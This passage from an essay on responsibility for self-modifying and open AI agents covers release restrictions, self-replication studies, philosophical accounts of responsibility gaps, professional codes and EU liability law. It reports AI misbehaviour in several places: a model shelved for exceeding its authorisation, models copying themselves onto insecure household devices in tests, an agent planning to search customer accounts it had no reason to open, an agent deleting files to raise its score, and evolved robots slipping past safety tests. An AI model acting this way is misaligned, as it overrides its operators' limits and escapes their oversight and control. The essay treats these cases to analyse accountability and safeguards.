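Two of the best-known restrictions on AI models in 2026 were mainly about misuse. In April, Anthropic gave only limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, rather than releasing it generally, because of its skill at finding software vulnerabilities. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra but restricted one ability. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full hacking capabilities. The version for ordinary customers refuses advanced hacking requests. A developer can divide access this way only while it hosts the model, because anyone with the weights could try to train the refusals away.

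The third case was about the model's own behaviour. According to Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. Vetting customers would not have solved this, since an honest customer's agent might also exceed its instructions. A researcher might withhold a self-modifying agent for the same reason.

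Critics have repeated the old complaint about GPT-2, this time about Mythos. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* called Anthropic's handling of the model "fearmongering-as-hype". A company that announces a model is too dangerous to sell gains a reputation for powerful technology, but it also gives up sales. A motive to exaggerate does not show that the danger is false. The public cannot check whether the danger is real without access to the model, which is a good argument for the neutral board proposed in 2021.

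Developers of open models have also begun to release them in stages. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI, citing the risk of misuse, first let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 in controlled settings. It then widened access and offered an API, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Z.AI could have withdrawn the model at any point until it published the weights.

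### Self-replication by open models

Ray had to build self-replication into Tierra's ancestor by hand, and researchers now ask whether language models can replicate themselves. An early experiment at Fudan University used open models from Meta and Alibaba. BGR's *AI can now replicate itself* reports that in ten trials the models produced working copies of themselves 50 and 90 per cent of the time, respectively. The researchers had told the models to copy themselves and had given them the necessary tools, so the experiment showed that they could do it but not that they tend to do it without being told.

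Anthropic published a more worrying study on 12 October 2026, on whether models could find poorly protected household devices, break in, copy themselves there and continue without human help. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could complete many of the steps but struggled to finish the whole sequence. GLM-5.2 and stronger models finished it in tests from which the researchers had removed some of the security obstacles. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* adds that GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model tested that succeeded. The researchers also got 15 cheap Android TV boxes to run a fairly large model together, though slowly.

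Anthropic expects a model small enough for such devices could have the necessary skills by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their past rate. This forecast extrapolates from simplified tests, and Cybernews notes that wide autonomous spread is not imminent. Anthropic sells closed models and competes with the companies whose open models it tested, so an independent replication of the study would be valuable.

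Tom's Guide's *Anthropic warns AI could soon self-replicate across everyday smart devices* quotes the report as saying that such a replicator might take days to double in number, and that there would be no central point at which to shut it off. If the number of infected devices doubled every three days unchecked, one device would become 1.8 million in about nine weeks. That is roughly the size of Kimwolf, a network of hijacked Android devices that Cybernews reported on in 2025, so there are plenty of insecure devices to infect. The Morris worm spread much faster, but it could use only the few attack methods Morris had given it, whereas a model could work out how to get into a device it had never seen.

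A replicating model would combine the two dangers that the dispute usually treats separately. Someone might misuse it by launching it deliberately, but it would then keep running without that person and might do things they had not planned.

Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse, but they say they will add it if such evidence appears. Anthropic's study is a reason to reconsider, because a model can copy itself only if it can obtain its own weights. A hosted model would first have to steal them from its developer, whereas anyone can give an open model a copy of its weights. Z.AI, which helped write the framework, also made GLM-5.2.

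Since GLM-5.2 is already public, withholding another model of the same size and ability would do little to prevent replication. Anthropic recommends securing the devices, which would help no matter who releases which models. A much smaller model with the same skills would add more risk, even if it scored no higher than GLM-5.2 on any ability test, because it could run on a single cheap device instead of needing many together.

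## Responsibility: who answers for what nobody foresaw

Suppose an open-weight model copies itself onto thousands of household devices. The company that trained it never connected it to anything. The programmer who built an agent around it intended it for office work, and the user who started the agent gave it a harmless task. If none of them foresaw this, it may seem that nobody is to blame.

Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines would produce more and more cases in which a machine causes harm and no person had enough control over it to be fairly blamed. He called such a case a responsibility gap.

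### Matthias's argument

Matthias starts from how people assign responsibility for ordinary things. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, because everyone knows how candles behave. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible instead. But if a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars into a hole because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute signal delay, people hold nobody responsible, and society bears the loss.

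Learning machines upset this arrangement because they change their behaviour after leaving the factory. Matthias imagines a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower by trial and error. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented this, because the lifts had altered their own settings while in use. In outline, the argument is:

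1. People are to blame for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
2. For some of the things a learning machine does, neither its makers nor its operators have that knowledge or control.

Therefore, nobody is to blame for those things.

Matthias thinks the problem grows as programmers write less of the program themselves. A programmer who writes every line can find and fix any mistake. The knowledge in a neural network has no readable form, so its designer can only test how it behaves. If the network keeps learning in use, mistakes are unavoidable, because it learns by making them. In genetic programming, where simulated evolution writes the program, the programmer becomes what Matthias calls a creator of "software organisms", a description that also fits Ray.

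### What a builder has to foresee and control

The premise about knowledge is plausible only if it does not require knowing the harm in detail. Foreseeing the kind of harm is enough for blame, as it is for recklessness. A farmer who puts a bull in a field with a public footpath is to blame if it injures a walker, even though he could not know which walker it would charge.

This affects another of Matthias's examples, a robot dog that learns to gallop because galloping saves its battery, and then runs into a small child. He asks whether nobody is responsible because the development was unforeseeable. The galloping may have been unforeseeable, but anyone who sells a robot that moves around a family's flat can foresee that it may hit a child, whatever gait it learns, and could limit its speed. Similarly, the lift manufacturer could add a fixed rule, outside the part that learns, that sends a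 lift to anyone who has waited five minutes.

Matthias doubts that statistics would help. He says that even if 97 per cent of lifts run within 1 per cent of their best performance, there is no guarantee that a particular lift will. He is right, but we can blame a manufacturer without such a guarantee. A manufacturer that knows how often its lifts fail has accepted roughly that many failures by selling them, and people can ask whether it should have accepted them.

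The premise about control has a similar weakness. Builders who cannot control what a system does still decide whether to build it, what it can access, how long it runs and whether to release it. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, where he says a company might be responsible for selling learning lifts without proper warnings. But he calls that a different point and adds that there may have been no safe alternative.

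Researchers can usually run an experimental agent in isolation before putting it on the public internet. A remote clinic with no pathologist may need a machine that diagnoses cancer, but there is usually no urgent need to release an experimental agent.

Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, ask whether an agent that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for it. They conclude that a designer bears full responsibility for the behaviour of an agent with fixed rules, and still "retains strong moral responsibility" for one that can change all its rules. One reason to agree is that the designer chose to let the agent rewrite itself, knowing this would make it harder to predict.

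That choice is blameworthy only if it was bad given what the designer could have known. Suppose a researcher isolates a program properly, tests the isolation and watches the run, but the program escapes through a processor fault that no engineer had suspected. She chose to build the program, but it is hard to say what she did wrong. Matthias's conclusion holds here, although learning has little to do with it, since a program that never changed might have escaped the same way.

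### When nobody is to blame

Some philosophers see nothing alarming in such cases. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) calls them deflationists and discusses a version of the view from Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller. We accept that bridges and buildings sometimes collapse even when everybody took reasonable care. Simpson and Müller would accept such failures in AI too, provided society reduces both the total risk and the risk to each person, and sets the tolerated rate of failure as low as the technology allows.

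Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this comes close to assuming what needs proof, because people still dispute whether anyone can set standards of reasonable care for AI as engineers do for bridges. The objection is strong for open-ended agents, whose failure rates nobody knows, but weaker for the safeguards around them. People have plenty of experience closing network connections and limiting permissions, so a researcher who skipped those steps cannot use uncertainty about AI as an excuse.

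Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also explain what goes wrong when nobody is to blame. Builders have less reason to be careful if they expect to be excused, victims are less likely to receive compensation, and angry people may look for a scapegoat.

### Blame, payment and explanation

Matthias mostly treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, which makes the gap look wider than it is. Blame is a response to wrongdoing, while liability determines who pays, and the law sometimes makes people pay without fault, as with some defective products. People can also owe an explanation when they have done nothing wrong and owe no money. So even when nobody is to blame for an accident, someone may have to pay and several people may have to explain what happened.

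Santoni de Sio and Mecacci divide the responsibility gap into four:

- In a culpability gap, nobody meets the conditions for blame. This is the gap Matthias described.
- In a moral accountability gap, people cannot explain their own part in what happened, like a doctor who cannot say why a machine reached the diagnosis she passed on.
- In a public accountability gap, citizens cannot get an explanation from a public body, perhaps because a private contractor wrote the system and keeps its workings secret.
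- In an active responsibility gap, the people who build or use a system do not realise that preventing harm is their job, or lack the ability or motivation to do it.

The division is useful because the remedies differ. Good logs help a researcher explain what a self-modifying agent did, but they will not help if it never occurred to the researcher that strangers' inboxes were their responsibility. Making a company pay compensates the victim but does not explain what the agent did.

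Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that AI accidents leave too many people responsible, not too few. He uses "responsibility" to mean answerability, which can include a duty to explain one's conduct to those it harmed. He holds that people are answerable for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against that type of harm, even if they were not at fault.

Kiener's main example, taken from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. Nobody should blame the driver, but it would be callous of him to say that the death had nothing to do with him. The parents may ask him what happened, and he owes them an answer, even if he can say only that he did his best. Kiener supports this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner, that a reason for doing something does not vanish when we fail to do it. Parents who fail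 to take their children to the beach today have a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. Similarly, the driver had a duty to guard against hitting people, and now that he has hit someone, answering to the family is part of the next best thing he can do.

Kiener acknowledges that most philosophers do not count this as genuine responsibility, and he offers his view as the best explanation of such cases, not as a proof. The view also leaves open whether anyone is to blame. But if an agent has deleted your files, it is still valuable to have people who must answer your questions.

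How much a builder must answer for depends on how broadly we describe the type of harm. An agent's builder has a duty to guard against damage to strangers' files, so she must answer for such damage however the agent causes it. If a program did a kind of harm that nobody had imagined, it would be less clear that anyone had a duty to guard against it.

### Moral luck

Two researchers, Ruth and Amir, each leave the same self-modifying agent running overnight on a university server. Both know they should close the network connection, and neither bothers. Ruth's agent spends the night on its test problems. Amir's agent, because it drew a few different random numbers, sends so many requests to a clinic's booking system that patients cannot make appointments the next morning. Most people would be angrier with Amir, although he did the same thing as Ruth.

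Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel discussed this kind of problem in 1976 under the name "moral luck". We tend to think people are to blame only for what they can control, yet we blame them more when something beyond their control turns out badly.

One answer is that Ruth and Amir are equally to blame. They took the same risk with the same knowledge, so if one of them was reckless, both were, whatever happened afterwards. Others think results affect blame. The law often punishes a dangerous driver who kills someone more heavily than one who hits nobody, and few people think this is simply a mistake.

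Separating blame from answerability removes much of the conflict. Ruth and Amir deserve the same criticism for leaving the connection open. Amir also owes the clinic an explanation, an apology and help with the damage. Ruth owes none of these because she harmed no one. Some disagreement remains, since many people would still say Amir did something worse.

A laboratory has a practical reason to treat equally careless researchers alike, whether or not their runs cause trouble. If a careless run has a 2 per cent chance of causing trouble, a laboratory that disciplines only the people whose runs go wrong will overlook about 49 careless researchers out of 50. It may also judge the one it catches too harshly, because a danger looks more obvious once it has happened. Colleagues could avoid this by judging the written plan for a run without knowing the outcome. They might find that an unlucky researcher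 had been careful and that a lucky one had not. In the UK tests of July 2026, for instance, the malicious code did no harm because a maintainer noticed it, and the evaluators deserve no credit for that.

### Many hands

Accidents often have several contributors, each of whom did something small or fairly reasonable, which political theorists call the problem of many hands. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that long before machines could learn, government departments and companies could cause harm for which no individual was to blame. AI systems involve more people, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that the more complex a system is, the harder it is to assign responsibility when something goes wrong.

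Kiener imagines a self-driving car whose software, designed by Carol, sometimes mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road and speeds up. The car's owner, Dan, has fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip poorly in the wet. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused a crash alone, but together they cause one on a foggy day. Kiener thinks Carol and Dan must both answer for it, and more contributors would not excuse either of them. The size of a contribution can affect how strong the duty to answer is and whom it makes sense to ask first.

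Suppose an AI agent sends a damaging false message about a stranger. With so many people answerable, each may refer the victim to the next. To prevent this, we can ask what each of them decided.

| Contributor | What they decide | When they might be to blame | What they can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model maker | How to train the model, and what to tell users about its faults | They knew that the model often exceeds its instructions and kept quiet | Correct or withdraw a hosted model; issue a warning about open weights |
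| Framework author | Which tools the agent has, and when it asks for permission | They let it send messages without asking, by default | Change the default and tell users why |
| Person who modifies the software | Which protections the new version keeps | They removed the request for permission and did not say so | Withdraw the version or label it clearly |
| Operator | Which accounts the agent can use, what it is for, and who supervises it | They left it unsupervised among strangers | Stop it, explain, apologise and correct the message |

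People who modify software take over some or all of the author's responsibility. If someone removes the step where an agent asks permission before sending anything, the author is much less to blame for what the agent then sends. But the author is more to blame if they knew that most users removed this step because the requests were so tiresome.

The operator is usually the right person to ask first, because they can stop the run immediately. But operators may know the least about how the software works, and they can fairly expect the others to have warned them. A researcher who writes an agent and runs it on somebody else's model is both author and operator, so they can refer only questions about the model to someone else.

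The people who let a self-modifying agent change its own code are responsible for the changes it makes. The agent should not count as another contributor, because it cannot compensate anybody and blaming it would let the people involved avoid questions about their own choices.

### Duties that need no foresight

People who could not have foreseen an accident may have an excuse for it, but that excuse does not cover what they do after they learn of it. Some duties therefore apply even to builders who could predict very little.

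Somebody has to watch a system after its release, because nobody can respond to a problem they have not noticed. OpenAI took a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended to conclude that its own agents were probably responsible. Researchers who publish code cannot watch every copy, but they can read users' reports and investigate the serious ones.

Builders and operators also need to keep records of which version ran, what it had permission to do, what it changed and who approved it. Without such records on Moltbook, nobody could reliably tell which posts were the agents' own.

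The people affected need someone to contact. The operator of MJ Rathbun was anonymous, so Shambaugh had no named person to hold to account. An agent that writes to strangers should give them the address of a person who reads the replies. A researcher who fears harassment could use an institution's address.

Operators must be able and willing to stop the system. The method for stopping it should not depend on anything the system may break. The instructions for stopping the Morris worm, for example, depended on the network the worm had overloaded. After stopping the system, the operator should tell the people affected, undo whatever changes can be undone, and help with the cost of the rest.

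Finally, builders should report surprises to one another, including harmless ones. Pilots in the United States can report near misses confidentially to NASA, so that others can learn from them before anyone dies. The collection of stories by Lehman and colleagues shared surprises from digital evolution in a similar way, though nobody had to contribute. Once a surprise is published, other builders also have less excuse for failing to foresee a similar one.

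These duties should grow with what the system can affect and how many people use it. They take time, and it would be unreasonable to demand them of a student who posts a hundred lines of artificial-life code that cannot affect anything outside its own window. An author who no longer wants to maintain a popular agent can say so publicly and look for a successor.

### Evolving robots

If physical robots evolve, one that hurts somebody may be many generations removed from anything a person designed. In *Robot Evolution* (2021), Eiben, Ellers and colleagues consider how to keep this process under control. A computer mutates or combines the designs of robots that performed well, and 3D printers and robot arms build the offspring. In 2021 most of this evolution still happened in simulation, but researchers had built semi-automated facilities that could produce the robots. Eiben and colleagues call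 this second-order engineering, because people design the process that designs the robots.

They describe three risks. Robots might multiply until they use up local space, energy or materials, as a plague of locusts can without much intelligence. They might evolve behaviour that helps with their task but harms people, such as cutting up car tyres for the rubber. Or they might become so capable that they end up arranging people's lives.

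Eiben and colleagues' main proposed safeguard is to allow reproduction only in a central facility. Its staff could count the robots, limit how many are made each day, test each one before releasing it, and stop evolution with a kill switch. The daily limit makes the testing practical. If every robot built one copy a week, a single robot would become 1,024 in ten weeks, whereas a facility limited to ten a day would need only enough staff to test ten a day.

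Eiben and colleagues expect evolution to find ways around the safeguards. Robots might stop sharing data about what they do, so each would carry a recorder like those on aircraft. Robots with big eyes or appealing sounds might survive more often because people could not bring themselves to switch them off.

Eiben and colleagues borrow a test from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven. A system's behaviour should follow human interests and be traceable to at least one person who understands how the process works and why it matters morally. Eiben and colleagues admit that nobody yet understands robot evolution well enough to meet this test, and they are unsure how far the designers are responsible for effects several generations later.

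Under their proposal, the staff could examine each new design before the printers build it, and destroy it if it fails a safety test. Building even a fiftieth-generation robot would then be a decision by people who could have refused. Much of the responsibility would pass from the original designers to whoever approves the offspring, rather than fading with each generation. But their approval is only as reliable as the test, and robots could evolve to get past it, as Ofria's digital organisms did.

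Researchers who evolve software on their own computers can adopt this arrangement by having someone approve each new version before it runs outside the sandbox. Once the software is public, anyone can copy it without a factory, and each user has to decide whether to check new versions.

### Duties to the systems themselves

Eiben and colleagues also ask whether using the kill switch on evolved robots would be like switching off a machine or like killing a living being. The answer depends on whether artificial life can matter morally for its own sake. In *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be*, Witkowski and Schwitzgebel (2024) say this is possible under certain conditions. Many philosophers require consciousness or the capacity to suffer, while some think life itself has value. If a system does matter morally, its creators may owe it more than a stranger would, as parents do with a child, because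 they made it vulnerable and dependent without its consent. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel recommend not creating AI systems when it would be unclear whether they deserve the same moral consideration as human beings. There is little reason to think that Tierra's organisms could suffer, so Ray probably wronged none of them by ending a run. If a researcher had to stop a system whose moral status was less clear to protect bystanders, she could save a copy instead of deleting it.

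## Professional codes and law: the standards a release is judged by

Researchers are more likely to watch their software, keep records and repair damage if a profession, a publisher or a court expects them to. Artificial-life researchers have been asking for rules for their field since at least 2000.

### The artificial-life field

That year Bedau, McCaskill and colleagues listed fourteen problems for the field in *Open Problems in Artificial Life*, the last being to establish ethical principles. Ray was one of the nine authors. They sorted the ethical issues into four groups: harm to the biosphere, effects on how people value human life, the treatment of new life forms, and the risks of exploiting the research, including conflicts of interest when armies or companies fund it. They worried about artificial organisms spreading on the internet, and asked readers to imagine how much worse computer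 viruses would be if they evolved. They also asked whether anyone has a right to introduce self-spreading systems to solve an immediate problem, but didn't answer or propose a rule.

In *A Case for Investigating the Ethics of Artificial Life* (2003), Thiel, Bergmann and Grey discussed how people should treat digital life forms, but not the risks to people. They planned to draft guidelines, and suggested that university ethics committees might need to review some experiments if the organisms' own interests turned out to matter. A committee working on that basis would review a program only if it might suffer, so it would not have reviewed the Morris worm, despite the risk to other people's computers. Later work in the field's journal, including Witkowski and Schwitzgebel's, has also concentrated on what people owe to artificial life.

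The International Society for Artificial Life, founded in 2001, does not appear to have adopted rules on containment or release. Its stated values include minimising harm to "life as we know it" and guiding scholars in ethical research, but its *Code of Conduct* covers how members treat one another, for example when they ask questions after a talk. The code's penalties include a ban on publishing in the society's venues, so the society could enforce a rule about careless releases if it adopted one.

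Its annual conference is similar. ALIFE 2026's *Call for Papers* included ethics and existential risks among the topics but contained no request for authors to describe their safeguards. The conference's *ALife Conference AI Policy* covered a separate issue, requiring authors to disclose any use of AI in writing their papers.

One workshop, ALIFE 2026's *Artificial Life in the Wild*, came closer. It invited work on releasing artificial life into shared environments, looking after it there and decommissioning it, and asked for two-page field reports on what broke and what surprised the researchers. Joel Lehman, who led the collection of surprises from digital evolution, was one of the organisers. Such reports could eventually give the field enough experience to write rules, but the workshop's call for discussion places no obligations on researchers.

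### The ACM Code

Researchers who write software already have a general professional standard in the Association for Computing Machinery's *Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct* (ACM, 2018), which directly addresses unpredictable systems. Under principle 2.5, nobody should deploy a system whose future risks they cannot reliably predict unless they frequently reassess those risks as the system changes in use. Keith Miller and Marty Wolf, two of the three philosophers of computing who argued that designers stay responsible for agents that rewrite themselves, helped lead the drafting. Eugene Spafford was also on the drafting task force.

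The principle restricts deployment, so a researcher may build an unpredictable agent and run it in isolation. Once the agent is in use, someone has to keep assessing it, even if it tested well before launch. The ACM Code doesn't specify how often. It would make sense to reassess a self-modifying agent whenever it accepts a change to its own code or someone gives it a new tool, permission or language model. The Mendel Gödel Machine was allowed 24 self-modifications. Reviewing each for half an hour would take 12 hours, which a research group could manage. If an agent changed itself 24 times a day, the group would have to add reviewers, slow the changes or freeze the code.

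The reassessment also has to cover more than one run. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two existing methods in which an agent writes notes after each task and reads them before later ones. In 17 of 24 comparisons, identical runs varied more with the notes than without them. On WebArena, a set of 812 web-browsing tasks, one method raised the success rate by a statistically insignificant 1.5 percentage points when the tasks came in their usual order, which happened to start with the easier ones. When the researchers shuffled the tasks, the same method lowered the rate by about 4.5 points.

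One of the notes shows what a reviewer might look for. The agent had to find how much a customer had spent at a shop on a certain day. It correctly answered $0.00, but the scoring program accepted only "0" and marked the answer wrong. The agent then wrote itself a note to check other user accounts, email addresses and phone numbers when an order is missing. Following the note could only waste time in the test, but in a real company the agent might look through accounts it had no legitimate reason to open, even though its code and permissions had not changed since someone approved it.

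Published code is harder to fit under principle 2.5, because ACM does not define deployment. If publishing counts as deployment, an author who cannot reassess every copy should not publish an unpredictable agent. If only running the agent counts, each user has the duty to reassess it. The second reading is more practical, and it lets researchers share code for study. But it works only if users know they have this duty, so the author should tell them.

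One of ACM's hypothetical case studies supports reviewing publication separately from the research. A medical researcher wants to release the source code of a tool that links anonymous records, so that others can find its bugs. An ethics board has already approved the study, but ACM advises the team to return to the board before releasing the code, because strangers could combine the tool with other data and identify people. A researcher with approval to run a self-modifying agent in a sandbox is in much the same position.

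Other principles deal with what happens around the agent:

- Under principle 1.2, people should carefully analyse a system's emergent properties, and if they cause harm by accident they should undo or reduce it as far as possible.
- Under principle 2.8, the fact that a system is open to the public does not by itself authorise someone to use it. This would apply to MJ Rathbun, whose operator sent an agent to a project that accepted contributions only from people.
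- Principle 3.7 concerns systems that become part of society's infrastructure. Where no suitable standard of care exists, computing professionals have a duty to see that someone develops one.

ACM is more tolerant of worms than Spafford was in 1994. In another invented case, a web host refuses to remove criminal customers, and a response team writes a worm to destroy their services. ACM considers this compatible with the code if the team has tried other approaches first and confines the damage to that host's systems. Confinement is hard to guarantee for a program that spreads by itself, as the researchers at Xerox PARC found. ACM compares the case to a real one from 2008, in which a network provider simply disconnected a similar host.

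The ACM Code has limited force. Anyone who sees a breach can report a member, and ACM can take remedial action, but it has little power over researchers who aren't members. For them, the Code may matter mainly as evidence, since a lawyer can cite principle 2.5 to show what a careful programmer would have done.

### Conference checklists

Conferences have some power over researchers who belong to no professional society, because they control what they publish. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, began asking authors for a statement on the broader impact of their work. The following year it replaced the statement with a checklist, where authors answer yes, no or not applicable to each question and give a short reason.

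Ye and colleagues marked the question about safeguards as not applicable, explaining that they had introduced no new datasets or models and saw no significant risk of misuse in the records of agent behaviour they were releasing. This was a fair answer, because they had re-tested other people's methods in a test environment, and the question covers only safeguards for releasing data or models "that have a high risk for misuse".

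The wording is more of a problem for someone who publishes a new self-modifying agent. The agent's code is neither a dataset nor, usually, a model, and the main worry is what it might do when an honest user runs it. Its builders could therefore truthfully answer "not applicable" and still release it with no sandbox. The checklist's question about broader impacts is a better fit. Its guidance mentions harm from technology that gives wrong results when used as intended, and it suggests monitoring how a system learns from feedback over time. But authors can satisfy it with a paragraph of discussion. It would be more useful to ask what the system could access during the experiments and what the published version can access by default.

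There is little evidence that such statements change what researchers do. Most studies of the NeurIPS statements have analysed their text, which cannot show whether anyone built a safer system as a result. The most encouraging evidence comes from a different procedure at Stanford University, which Bernstein and colleagues (2021) describe in *Ethics and Society Review*. Applicants for certain grants had to describe the risks their project posed to society and how they would reduce them, and they received no money until a panel was satisfied. The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year, and 58 per cent of the researchers who responded to a later survey said the process had influenced the design of their project.

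That figure relies on researchers' own reports, and there was no comparison group. But the timing of the review probably matters. The Stanford panel saw each project while the researchers could still change it, whereas authors usually complete a conference checklist after the last run, too late to affect what the agent did. A laboratory that wanted a checklist to improve containment would have researchers fill it in before the first run.

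### Research under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the broadest law on AI, but it exempts most research. Article 2 excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. A university researcher who evolves agents in a sandbox therefore needs no permission under the Act.

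The second exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, meaning outside a laboratory or simulation. For systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants, Articles 60 and 61 set conditions for such tests. The developer must submit a plan to a national authority and generally get the informed consent of the people taking part, who can withdraw at any time. It must also be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The test may normally last up to six months, with one possible six-month extension. These conditions resemble van de Poel's and show that legislators thought individual consent was workable for software.

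Most experimental agents are not high-risk in this sense. The Act sorts systems mainly by their intended use, and its list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit and policing but not contributing to open-source projects. If a European laboratory sent an agent like MJ Rathbun to contribute to strangers' projects, it might lose the second exclusion and still face few duties. It could also argue that the first exclusion protects it, because that exclusion has no explicit exception for real-world testing. Courts have not yet decided how the two exclusions interact.

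Article 50 could apply. It requires developers of systems meant to interact directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. This would help a maintainer decide how seriously to take an accusation, but it would not let the maintainer refuse to take part.

The Act also exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk, fall under Article 50 or do something the Act prohibits, such as certain kinds of manipulation. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as the language models that power most agents. Developers who publish the weights of such a model under a free licence can skip some of the paperwork, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Someone who builds an agent on another developer's model without altering the model is not normally the model's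 provider.

The Act has a rule that suits self-modifying systems, but it covers only high-risk ones. Developers must assess a high-risk system before selling it, and again after any substantial modification. If the system keeps learning after sale, changes that the developer specified in the first assessment do not count as substantial. A developer can specify in advance that an agent will adjust certain settings within a range. It is much harder to specify the changes an agent will make if it can rewrite any of its code, so such an agent might need repeated assessments. The rule therefore gives developers a reason to limit what an agent can change. It is not yet binding, because an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

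### The new Product Liability Directive

The AI Act sets out what developers must do before an accident but gives victims no general right to compensation. Their right to compensation comes partly from the Product Liability Directive of 2024, which replaces one from 1985. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the new directive into national law, and it applies to products that go on the market or into service after that date. No court has applied it yet, so any account of how it will work is based on its text.

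Under the directive, a person who suffers damage has to prove the damage, a defect in the product and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was at fault. The person need not have bought the product, so bystanders can claim. A licence that disclaims all responsibility does not defeat the claim.

The directive counts software as a product, which had long been disputed, whether it comes on a device or over the internet. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. When judging defectiveness, courts must consider the effect of any ability to learn or acquire new features after sale. The directive's introductory text adds that a manufacturer who designs "a product with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for harm that the behaviour causes. This largely closes the responsibility gap on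 compensation within the EU, at least for commercial products and the kinds of damage the directive covers.

One defence open to manufacturers is that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. The defence is unavailable if the defect comes from software, or from a lack of necessary updates, while the product is still under the manufacturer's control, which includes being able to supply updates. A maker of self-modifying software who can still update it therefore cannot use this defence, even if the product wrote the faulty code itself months after the sale. If an AI system's continuous learning changes it substantially, the introductory text treats the changed product as newly on the market from that moment.

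Another defence, known as the development-risk defence, protects a manufacturer if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge available, so a company cannot rely on its own engineers' ignorance of the problem. Countries may restrict the defence, and Finland and Luxembourg excluded it altogether under the 1985 directive.

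How far the defence protects the makers of open-ended software depends on how broadly courts describe the defect. Nobody could have discovered the exact code a company's agent would write, but if the defect is that the agent could delete a customer's files to improve its score, researchers had published an example of that behaviour by 2018. A German case under the old directive supports the broader description. A bottle of mineral water exploded because of a tiny flaw that the bottler could not have detected, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 1995 that the defence did not apply because people already knew that bottles could have such flaws. By the same reasoning, an agent's maker would be liable for a known kind of misbehaviour even if no test could have caught that instance. The defence would still be available for something like an unsuspected processor fault that let a program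 out of a sound sandbox.

Victims may struggle to prove a defect in software that has since rewritten itself. Courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume the product was defective if the company refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the victim shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. A company with good logs will be better able to rebut these presumptions.

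### A free agent inside a paid product

Suppose a university publishes a self-modifying agent free of charge under an open-source licence. A company builds it into a home assistant that organises files and messages, and sells the assistant across Europe. One customer's copy rewrites its tidying routine to free more disk space, and the new version deletes years of family photographs.

The customer can claim from the company. The directive does not apply to free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. According to its introductory text, when a manufacturer builds such software into a commercial product, victims can hold the manufacturer liable for the software's defects, but not the people who wrote it. The company therefore can't excuse itself by saying the faulty part came from the university. It chose the component, was paid for the product and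 could have tested it or removed the agent's ability to change itself.

The university's position would change if it supplied the agent commercially. Charging for the agent would normally count as commercial supply. So would supplying it in exchange for personal data, unless the university used the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. If the university licensed a special version to the company for a fee, the university could count as the manufacturer of a defective component under the directive, and the customer could claim from either the university or the company.

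The directive covers only some kinds of damage, and several of the harms that open-ended agents have caused or might cause fall outside it.

| What the agent does | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Injures someone, or causes a medically recognised psychological illness | Yes |
| Deletes a family's photographs | Yes, for financial loss such as the cost of recovering them; payment for distress depends on national law |
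| Deletes a shop's accounts | No, because the data was for professional use |
| Publishes a false accusation about a stranger | Not for damage to the person's reputation alone |
| Overloads a clinic's booking system | Not for the clinic's losses, since only individuals can claim; a patient whose health suffered might |

For the rest, and for any claim against the university, victims have to use other national laws, most of which require fault. The customer could argue that because the agent could delete files, publishing it without a warning or a sandbox was careless. The university could reply that it published the agent for research, described its dangers and left the company to decide what was safe to sell. A clear notice about the conditions under which the researchers had tested the agent would help the university a great deal, but its case would be weaker if it knew that the company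 was ignoring the notice and said nothing. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025.

The AI Act would add little in this example. The university's research and free release are largely exempt, and a home assistant that organises files is not normally high-risk. If the company sold the same agent for screening job applicants, it would have the Act's duties for high-risk systems once those take effect. The Act does not require the supplier of a free and open-source tool to sign an agreement with the company about meeting those duties.

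### Negligence and strict liability in the United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of the directive, and private claims for compensation depend mostly on state law. A victim who sues for negligence generally must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a kind of loss the law covers. The harm must also be among the risks that made the conduct careless, but courts do not usually require the defendant to have foreseen exactly how it would happen.

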